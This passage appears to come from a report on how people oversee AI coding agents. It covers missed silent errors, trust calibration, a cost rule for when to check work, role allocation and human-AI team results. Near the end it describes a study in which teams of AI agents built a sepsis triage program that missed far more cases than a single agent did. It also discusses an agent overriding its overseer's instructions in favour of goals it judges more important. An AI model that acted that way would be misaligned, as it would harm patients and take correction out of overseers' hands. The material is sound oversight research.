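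They fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a recorded result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded, so a manager couldn't have used it to decide which programs needed further review.

These participants were not clicking "approve" without looking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

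| Stage | Attempts that reached it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two by reading or checking the code in less targeted ways.)

The largest loss comes between the first two stages. Many participants reran an example they already had or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, and the silent error made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, participants had to ask what could go wrong with this particular program. In five cases, participants had output in front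 of them that exposed the error but didn't recognise it.

One participant who had seen both the example and the supplied tests pass said, "I assumed the solution was correct." This is close to automation bias, except that the participant relied on passing tests rather than a computer aid.

After the first round, participants saw how well their programs had actually performed. In the second round, they fixed 51% of the silent errors, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often (about 92% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second), but they recognised errors better. Their confidence barely changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone had already done one round.

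Programming skill helped, with self-described beginners fixing 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they recognised the error. A company that measures oversight by counting clicks or comments could therefore easily reward less effective reviewers.

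A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a program with failing tests. When one correct program came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The tasks were short and the stakes low. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. That rate may also be higher than reviewers would achieve in practice. Two-thirds of the programs started with an error, and one-third had a silent one, but the research on rarity suggests that people would find a smaller share of errors if only one program in a hundred had one. Larger projects would also give reviewers many more places to look.

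### The effort of checking

Careful checking is tiring, which may help explain why people do less of it than they intend. Guangrui Fan and colleagues presented an experiment on this at the 2026 CHI conference. Sixty people worked on three Python tasks, and the researchers compared three ways of using the same AI model (suggestions in the code, a chat window and structured prompts) with using no AI. According to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, AI help reduced workload, saved time and produced more correct programs.

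But participants' stress and fatigue rose during the tasks, and the effort of verification partly accounted for the increase. Fan and colleagues estimated that effort from signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switches between activities. Most participants had only one session, so the experiment can't show how tired someone would be after a year of reviewing an agent's work.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help increased the workload of people trying to understand code, regardless of the program's size or their experience. The proposed explanation is that they still had to understand the code while also managing the AI and comparing its answers with their own understanding. Without AI help, more experienced Java programmers read code more efficiently than less experienced ones, but they needed just as much extra attention when using the AI.

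The two results are compatible if AI saves effort mainly by taking over the writing. An overseer of a coding agent mostly reads and checks, so asking a second AI system to explain the agent's edits may give the overseer one more thing to check.

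## Calibrated trust

An overseer can't check everything a capable agent does, and trust influences how much of its work they accept unchecked. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose something.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or actions without checking them. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, mainly how well it does the job. A developer who barely trusts a coding agent may still accept its work without checking it because a release is due in an hour. The agent may also be better at that task than the developer thinks.

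According to Lee and See, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk and lack of time also influence this process. Self-confidence strongly affects reliance, and operators who trust themselves but doubt the automation tend to do the work by hand. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that performed exactly as well. Telling overseers to trust an agent less may therefore do little to make them check it more, particularly if they already distrust it but have no time to check.

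In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms "misuse" for relying too much on automation and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would help. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a faulty navigation system when they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse occurred at some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers.

Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which designers cause when they ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of cases without a fault. If one case in 1,000 has a fault, about ten alarms in eleven are false, and operators will soon ignore the alarm.

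### Why questionnaires and behaviour come apart

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, reliance with logs of what people do, and trustworthiness by testing the system on tasks with known answers. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), the questionnaire and the logs gave quite different results. Fifty-four people each played two rounds of a computer game in which they and a robot moved boxes out of a house. For half of them, the robot was set to fail repeatedly in the second round by breaking eight boxes, putting four in the wrong place and going for three out of order.

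Average trust in that group fell from 4.15 to 1.44 on a five-point scale, while the other group's hardly changed. The effect on players' behaviour was much less clear. Players with the failing robot asked it for help 4.9 times on average, down from 7.0, and carried fewer boxes with it, but neither change differed significantly from the other group's. They did take longer to answer the robot's calls for help, about 30 seconds instead of 15.

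With 27 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate changes in behaviour. The game also limited how players could act on distrust, because those who had stopped trusting the robot still couldn't move the heavy boxes alone. Developers whose employer requires them to use an agent are in a similar position. Their manager could learn from a staff survey that they distrust the agent and still not know whether they check its work.

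A questionnaire can even be misleading about how well people will monitor automation. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

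### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's capability. Too much trust (overtrust) can lead to misuse, and too little (distrust) can lead to disuse. To measure calibration, researchers need trust and capability on the same scale, but a trust rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. It is more direct to ask a developer how many of an agent's next 100 refund edits will be correct, then count how many are.

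Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three agents get 70%, 90% and 99% of their work right, and a developer expects 85%, 86% and 88%. The developer's average estimate is correct, but the individual estimates give little help in deciding which agent to watch.

Lee and See also distinguish two kinds of specificity in trust. Trust has high functional specificity when it is placed in particular functions of a system, as when a developer trusts an agent with page layout but not with refunds. It has high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability as they happen, for example after an overnight model update.

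People can trust some parts of a system more than others. In experiments with simulated process plants, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. Making such distinctions may be harder with a coding agent, which handles refunds and page layout through the same window and in the same confident prose. Permission settings can add to the problem, because a user who means to trust the agent with one routine script can end up trusting it with nearly everything. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. The company counted 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same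 freedom.

### When a check is worth its cost

Lee and See mention an idea of Neville Moray's, that operators may monitor automation in a "eutactic" way, which balances the cost of monitoring against the probability of failure. A simple rule captures this balance. An overseer should check a piece of work when

(1 − r) × d × L > c,

where r is the agent's reliability on this kind of task, d is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of checking.

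The rule follows from comparing the expected loss with and without a check. Without one, the expected loss is (1 − r) × L. With one, the overseer spends c and still suffers the errors that the check misses, so the expected loss is c + (1 − r) × (1 − d) × L. The check therefore reduces the expected loss by (1 − r) × d × L − c.

Suppose each undetected error by an agent loses $10,000, and a $20 check finds 40% of errors. If the agent is 99% reliable, the check saves 0.01 × 0.4 × $10,000 = $40 on average, so it is worth doing. If the agent is 99.8% reliable, the check saves only $8, which is less than it costs. The check breaks even at 99.5% reliability.

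Overseers rarely know r, so they use their trust as an estimate of it. An overseer who believes that the 99% agent is 99.8% reliable will skip checks that would have saved more than they cost. One who makes the opposite mistake will spend $20 per check to save $8. Resolution also matters, since many people would give both agents the top mark on a five-point scale.

The result is just as sensitive to d, the share of errors a reviewer catches. If d is only 13.6%, the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, a check on the 99% agent saves $13.60 and no longer covers its cost. The overseer could skip the check, but improving it might be wiser.

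False alarms add to the cost of checking. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound work and each of those rejections costs $300 in delay and rework, that adds almost $30 per check, and the $40 saving no longer justifies the check.

An overseer should also count only the errors that other safeguards miss. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer whose time costs $100 an hour spends five seconds, or about 14 cents, reviewing each command. At the testers' catch rate, manual review is worth the money if a dangerous command would cost more than about $1,000. But the testers refused only 6 of the 116 planted commands that Anthropic's automatic check allowed. With that check already running, manual review would stop only 6 more of the 1,053 planted commands, or about 0.6%, and the threshold would rise to about $24,000. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes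 to production systems themselves, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

### One level of trust for many kinds of work

An overseer can estimate an agent's overall reliability perfectly and still check the wrong things. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks. It is 99.8% reliable on 950 routine edits and 95% reliable on 50 changes to refunds. It makes 4.4 errors on average, so its overall reliability is 99.56%, just above the break-even point. If the other numbers are as before, an overseer who applies the rule to that figure will check nothing.

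| Policy | Cost of checking | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $44,000 | $44,000 |
| Check everything | $20,000 | $26,400 | $46,400 |
| Check only refund changes | $1,000 | $34,000 | $35,000 |

Checking only the refund changes is cheapest because each of those checks saves $200, while checking a routine edit saves $8. The overall figure doesn't show this difference. In practice, the loss will also vary by task, which makes a single level of trust even less useful.

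### How trust changes after a failure

Trust takes time to catch up with a system's performance. Lee and See report that trust drops most right after a fault, with smaller effects afterward, and recovers gradually. An exponential curve fits this pattern fairly well. Its time constant, a measure of temporal specificity, sets how quickly trust catches up. In one study, an equation of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on automation.

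A fault's predictability can affect trust as much as its size does. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged operators' trust more than a large, constant error did. When a fault persists, trust declines until operators understand it and learn to work around it. A developer may find it easier to work with an agent that always gets time zones wrong than with one that occasionally changes an unrelated file.

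Trust may not recover fully even after the system improves. Operators who have switched to manual control can't see an automatic controller doing well, so they get no reason to change their minds. Similarly, someone who gave up on a coding agent a year ago may not know how much more capable it has become. Trust also reinforces itself, because people monitor a system less once they trust it and so miss some of its faults.

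This feedback may help explain why, according to the National Academies, people's trust tends to split into two clusters after highly reliable automation fails. They report that differences in people's general disposition to trust don't explain the split well. With trust divided this way, an average score would describe few people.

### Delegation in a quiz tournament

Experts given quick feedback on AI systems still misjudge when to rely on them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. The tournaments tested two decisions about reliance separately. In one type of question, an agent could buzz in and answer by itself, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could prevent this by muting the agent for the rest of the game, but they had to decide whether to let it answer before seeing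 what it would say. In the other type, players gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two agents, and then chose a final answer.

Teams trusted their agents sometimes too much and sometimes too little. Gor and colleagues compared the timing of each muting decision with the best moment in hindsight. Only 9% of decisions came at that moment. Another 73% came too late, after the agent may already have lost points, and 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average in a game of twenty. Even so, eight of the nine teams scored more with muting than they would have by leaving their agents on throughout. Teams also muted agents up to 30% more often on topics where the agents were weak, such as music, so their trust varied somewhat with the agents' ability on each topic.

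Players did much better when they could see the answers. They abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time, and failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped. But when one agent agreed with a player's wrong answer, the player failed to adopt the other agent's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Players' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first guesses.

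Players also improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at the start of the tournament and 75.0% by the end. But players learned the correct answer soon after each question, while a developer who accepts a silent error may never learn of it. The agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, were also right only 30% to 80% of the time, which gave players far more failures to learn from than a current coding agent would on routine work.

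### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people's use of Claude Code varies with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

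Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble and intervene. This is plausible, and it would count against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention. But someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, so the change of settings alone would cause some rise in interruptions. The most experienced users may also have worked differently from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February was a very heavy user.

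Anthropic's model sorted a sample of 500,000 user interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions like these show that users were following the work to some degree. To judge whether users' trust was calibrated, researchers would also need to know how many errors passed without an interruption, which usage logs don't show.

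### Unknown reliability on new tasks

The checking rule depends on r, and nobody knows r for a new kind of task. Even on familiar work, it takes a lot of evidence to establish that an agent meets the threshold. To be 95% confident that an agent is more than 99.5% reliable, an overseer who notices every error would need to see about 600 tasks in a row without one. If checks find only 40% of errors, the overseer would need about 1,500 clean results, and the agent's developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

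Outside evidence is often limited for open-ended work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

This is a serious objection to using the rule for exact calculation, but the rule still gives some guidance. An overseer can calculate the break-even reliability from the other three numbers and ask whether there is good reason to think the agent exceeds it. With a loss of $10,000, the overseer must be confident that the agent makes fewer than one error in 200 tasks, and should assume by default that a new kind of task doesn't meet that standard. Early checks are also worth more than the rule implies, because each one improves the estimate of r for later tasks. Checking a random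 sample even after trust has grown keeps the estimate current.

### Trust as a relation between two parties

Another objection is that calibration treats trust as one person's assessment of a machine that doesn't change. In 2021 Erin Chiou and John D. Lee (of Lee and See) proposed a relational account in which trust develops through repeated interactions that both sides shape. The National Academies adopted much of this account and quote its conclusion that calibrated trust alone isn't sufficient for superior performance. For example, if a person and a machine tend to fail on the same cases, knowing when to doubt the machine doesn't help, because the person would get those cases wrong too. It can also be right to rely on a machine that is worse than the person at a task, if this frees the person for something more important.

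The checking rule can accommodate both points. Shared weaknesses mean a low d, and c includes the value of other work the person could be doing. The rule accounts less well for the parties changing each other, because it takes r as given. A developer can make the agent more reliable on a task by explaining how the shop rounds refunds, and the agent can do the same by asking. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

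Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, want to make the relational account measurable. (This Lee is Jessica Lee.) They argue that giving people more information won't be enough, partly because too much of it can tire them into handing decisions to the machine. Their central concept is responsivity, a system's ability to anticipate what a situation requires and respond usefully. They propose five criteria:

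- **Ability:** the system has the resources for its task and tells the person in good time when it doesn't.
- **Human-centredness:** it anticipates the person's needs and notices when they miss a signal.
- **Collaboration:** it is clear who does what, and the system takes initiative where appropriate.
- **Contextualisation:** it monitors its surroundings and its own capabilities for changes.
- **Prioritisation:** it puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with those of the person working with it.

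The criteria are preliminary, since Chiou and Lee found support for each in existing studies but had yet to turn them into a rating scale and test it with people. The last criterion is also awkward for oversight, because an agent that sets aside its overseer's instructions in favour of what it takes to be the organisation's goals might be right, but the overseer couldn't safely leave that judgment to the agent. The relational account seems most useful as advice on how to raise r and d, but overseers still have to decide which work to check.

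### Rare disasters

Calibration can also fail to protect people from the errors of very reliable agents. If an agent is 99.99% reliable and the other numbers stay the same, a check costs $20 and saves 40 cents on average. A well-calibrated overseer will stop checking and let through about ten errors over 100,000 tasks, which is sensible if each error costs $10,000.

But losses are seldom the same size. If one of those ten errors costs $5 million, the average loss is $509,000, a check saves $20.36 on average, and checking every task just pays for itself. The decision now depends almost entirely on an event that happens once in 100,000 tasks, which is too rare for most organisations to estimate from their own records. A small company that couldn't survive a $5 million loss shouldn't rely on averages. Reviewers would also probably catch fewer than 40% of errors this rare.

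An overseer can choose what to check according to L, since the possible damage is often easier to judge beforehand than the chance of an error. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The company's model classified the actions from limited context, so the true share could be higher. At that rate, about five of the 600 actions in the billing session would be irreversible, and the developer could examine those carefully however much they trusted the agent. The refund edit probably wouldn't be one of them, because a developer can easily restore the old code, even though money the shop has already paid out would be harder to recover.

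## Dividing roles between people and agents

An overseer who checks only an agent's irreversible actions has already divided the work, because the agent does nearly everything and the person keeps a few decisions. Role allocation is the decision about which tasks, checks and decisions fall to people and which to machines. Research on it began in 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote a report on the future of air traffic control. It included a short list of what people and machines each did better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce its eleven entries, paraphrased here:

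| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
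| Inductive reasoning (from particular cases to a general rule) | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and his colleagues described "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later ones would do. They were more careful than a literal reading of the list, in which a designer should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Much of the left-hand column is now out of date, since a coding agent can recall more facts than its user, find patterns in logs and improvise when a command fails. Judgment, the vaguest entry, is perhaps the one that remains most accurate.

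Fitts' list has remained in use anyway. A 1997 review cited by de Winter and Dodou found that designers still used the list, or variants of it, more than any other method. More recently, *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) tested it with a physical task shared by a person and a robot.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the practice of dividing work using lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). Such lists assume that a machine can take over one task without changing the others, which critics call the "substitution myth". Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. For example, a developer who uses a coding agent takes on the tasks of steering and checking it, which didn't exist when the designer divided up the old job.

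De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a theory of which tasks get automated, rather than as a design guide for engineers. It seems fairly accurate as a theory, but it doesn't help with the new work that automation creates. Dekker and Woods would instead ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?" But that question doesn't help an engineer decide what to let an agent do, such as whether to give it the password to the live database.

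### Interdependence analysis

The coactive design method of Johnson and colleagues, which supplied the properties of observability, predictability and directability, addresses both questions through interdependence analysis. The designer splits a job into subtasks and considers who could perform each one and who could support them. A performer may be able to do the whole subtask, do it but not with complete reliability, contribute with help, or not do it at all. A supporter may be able to make the work more efficient or more reliable, may be required for the work to be done, or may be unable to help. Wherever support would be useful, the designer works out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct for that support to happen.

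Suppose an online shop stores refunds in dollars, and an agent has to convert two million records to whole cents while customers keep ordering. The ratings below are illustrative:

| Subtask | Agent | Developer | What each needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a rule for fractions of a cent | Can contribute with help | Required | The agent shows records on which the possible rules give different results, and the developer picks a rule |
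| Write the conversion script | Can do it, not fully reliably | Makes it more reliable | The developer can find the rounding rule in one place |
| Rehearse on a copy | Can do it all | Makes it more reliable | Both see total refunds before and after |
| Back up the database | Can do it, not fully reliably | Makes it more reliable | The developer sees a successful test restore |
| Start the live conversion | Able, but has no permission | Required | The agent reports any other job using the same records |
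| Stop if totals drift | Can do it all | Can help only if there is time | The script pauses after every 10,000 records, and the developer has a stop control outside the agent's chat window |

A designer who followed Fitts's list literally would probably give the agent almost every row, because it writes and runs scripts faster. The analysis shows that the developer matters most in the first row, since the agent may have no way of knowing how the shop's accountant treats fractions of a cent. It also shows where a person couldn't provide support in practice. If the script converted everything in nine seconds, even an attentive developer couldn't help in the last row. Pausing after each batch creates 200 points at which the developer could stop the script.

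The designer should also rate the reverse arrangement, in which the developer writes the script and the agent checks it. This may be slower, but the developer would understand the script better if it failed. The method's main weakness is that the ratings are judgments. "Not fully reliably" covers both an agent that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 99.9% of the time, and the two agents call for quite different roles.

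### Assigning each case to whoever is likelier to be right

Computer scientists have a more exact rule for work that consists of many similar cases. They call the approach "learning to defer". A program, here called the router, sends each case either to the model or to a person. If every error is equally bad, the router should choose the person when

P(h = y | x) > max P(y | x),

where x is everything the system can see about the case, y is the correct answer and h is the person's answer. The left side is the chance that the person is right. The right side is the chance that the best possible guess from x is right, and a real system uses its model's confidence as an estimate of this.

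Suppose a shop has to sort 1,000 refund requests into genuine and fraudulent ones:

| Requests | Model is right | Person is right | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 small | 95% | 85% | Model |
| 200 large | 70% | 90% | Person |

The model alone would get 900 right and the person alone 860. The rule gets 940 right, and the person has to look at only 200 requests.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, proved that a router reaches the lowest possible error rate only if it can separate the cases where the person is the better choice from all the others. Suppose 200 of the 800 small requests come from trade customers, and the person gets all of these right but only 80% of the other 600. The person's average on small requests is still 85%. A router that uses only this average leaves all 800 with the model, while one that can identify trade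 customers sends those 200 to the person and raises the total correct from 940 to 950.

The more specialized a person's expertise, the more detailed the router's model of it has to be. In the extreme, the router would predict so well when the person is right that the person might hardly be needed.

The problem is worse if the person uses information that the system doesn't have. Suppose those 200 requests are easy because the person remembers talking to the customers on the phone, and the records don't include those calls. The router has only the 85% average, so it sends all 800 to the model. More training on the same records can't recover the ten lost cases. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the person or the model is the better choice.

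This result is awkward for anyone who wants an agent to decide when to ask for help. A person can outperform the best possible model of the visible data only by knowing something the data doesn't include, so the cases where people have most to add are hard for the system to identify. Similarly, the agent in the billing session couldn't learn from the code how the shop kept its accounts, so it had little reason to refer the rounding rule to the developer.

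Nalisnick and colleagues suggest combining the person's and the model's answers when hidden information is important, but then the person has to answer all 1,000 requests. Combining can also go wrong when both use the same evidence, because a common method counts that evidence twice. When the researchers tested the method on 28,997 image classifications by 145 people, the best-calibrated model never produced the best combined result. In another test, the model saw photographs of skin lesions, while a simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Better calibration of the model did improve the combined result in that test.

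The theorem covers choices among fixed labels, whereas an agent may have thousands of possible next steps. It also assumes that the person and the model are both well calibrated, which Nalisnick and colleagues point out is hard to verify in practice. This assumption makes the negative result stronger, since real people and models will usually be a harder case.

### Do people and AI do better together?

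In the refund example, a good division of work beats either party alone, but experimental results have usually been less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older, non-generative AI. The experiments reported how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together.

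The analysis used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
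| AI better alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, because only about a tenth of the results came from them. But the difference between creative tasks and tasks that involved choosing was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying an idea and the AI filling in routine parts.

The last two rows matter more for oversight. In one set of experiments, people worked with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people using the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems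 they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in an approval step.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all absent from the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the underlying data may be wrong.

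In the newer studies, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports dividing the work rather than having a person review all of it, but the finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided tasks may have differed from the others in other ways. The earlier 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, and their gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

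Some combinations of people and AI succeed even at decisions. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and machines made different errors that partly cancelled out. Collecting several opinions is reasonable for a difficult diagnosis, but it would be far too slow for each of an agent's 600 actions.

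An overseer may still be worth having when the AI scores higher. The averages treat errors as roughly equal, but a reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy may also prevent a serious error, such as the deletion of a database. The results are, however, evidence against giving a person the final say on every routine decision that the AI makes better than they do.

### Roles that change during the work

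The simplest allocation is fixed. The agent converts the records, and the developer starts and stops the conversion. Everyone knows who does what, but the roles can't change if the developer is called away or the agent meets an unfamiliar problem. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a review that describes allocation as exploring trade-offs among several arrangements. The best arrangement may change during the job.

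Either the person or the system can reassign work between them. A person can use information that the system lacks. For example, someone who remembers a phone call with a customer can take over that customer's refund request, if they see it in time. But choosing what to reassign takes attention, and a person who badly needs to hand over some work may be too busy to decide which. The system can reassign work without adding to that load. It might respond to the difficulty of the task or to signs of the operator's workload, which predicted missed takeovers in the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues.

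Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a system of this kind. In their scenario, an officer and an AI system have an hour to judge whether a cyberattack on an air-defence network would do disproportionate harm to civilians. The AI's authority changes at the rate

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

Maathuis and Cools simulated an officer sharing work with an AI whose authority depends on trust, shared awareness and uncertainty. These start at 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 respectively, so the AI's authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. It rose slowly for the first half hour, but then trust collapsed and the AI abruptly lost its authority. A real officer would have got the work back when uncertainty was high, with little time to prepare. The model also lowers the AI's authority when the officer is overloaded, which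 gives the officer even more work, although it slows the arrival of new tasks to compensate. The simulation had no human participants and Maathuis and Cools chose the numbers themselves, so it shows how a plausible rule can behave badly, but not how often this would happen.

A change of roles can also leave people unsure who is in charge. In the Tempe crash, the car delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator, so she didn't know that she had to handle the emergency. People and agents can also both take charge of the same task. For example, a developer and an agent might both try to repair the same records and undo each other's changes.

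Making every transfer of control explicit is a sensible precaution. For example, an agent converting database records could stop after a batch, report which records it has converted, and stay paused until the developer accepts control. This works because the job can wait, whereas a moving car needs a safe automatic response in case nobody accepts control. The person should always be able to stop the agent without first working out who has control.

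Researchers know little about how well such precautions work. In their review of research on human-agent teams, Wang and colleagues note that roles keep changing as a team works and affect what its members tell each other. They also found that many studies don't address how teams adapt.

### Teams of several agents

Companies increasingly divide work among agents as well, and a clear division can leave nobody responsible for the whole. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people since the 1960s, called "diffusion of responsibility", in which each person is less likely to act because others could. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also affects agents.

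In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their assigned goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the other task, they built a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation.

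Srinivasan and colleagues gave each task either to a single agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager agent split the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. On the news task, the same model's team was only 3 points worse. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

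They then tried several remedies. The table shows how many percentage points some of them added to the ordinary team's safety score across all five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
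| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the finished program and able to change any file to fix a problem. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote the safety document, which set out what the whole system had to achieve. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy. The lead alone worked well on sepsis but made no clear difference on news.

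Some of the more obvious remedies failed on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close it either, and neither did requiring coders to escalate concerns to the manager. An escalation rule helps only if somebody notices a problem, and a coder that tests only its own part may never see what the finished program does to patients.

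To look for diffusion of responsibility, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. In the sepsis teams that the researchers examined most closely, all three behaviours were less common than with a single agent. Accounting for these behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage on sepsis from 24.1 points to 3.9, but on the news task only from 12.4 to 10.4, so most of the gap on the news task must have another cause. The safety document also seems to work differently, by making agents more cautious within their own parts of the program.

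The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the differences in safety. The evidence for why they did so is weaker, because the researchers did not assign agents to test or ignore anything. The study also covered only Claude models and goals that no program could fully meet.

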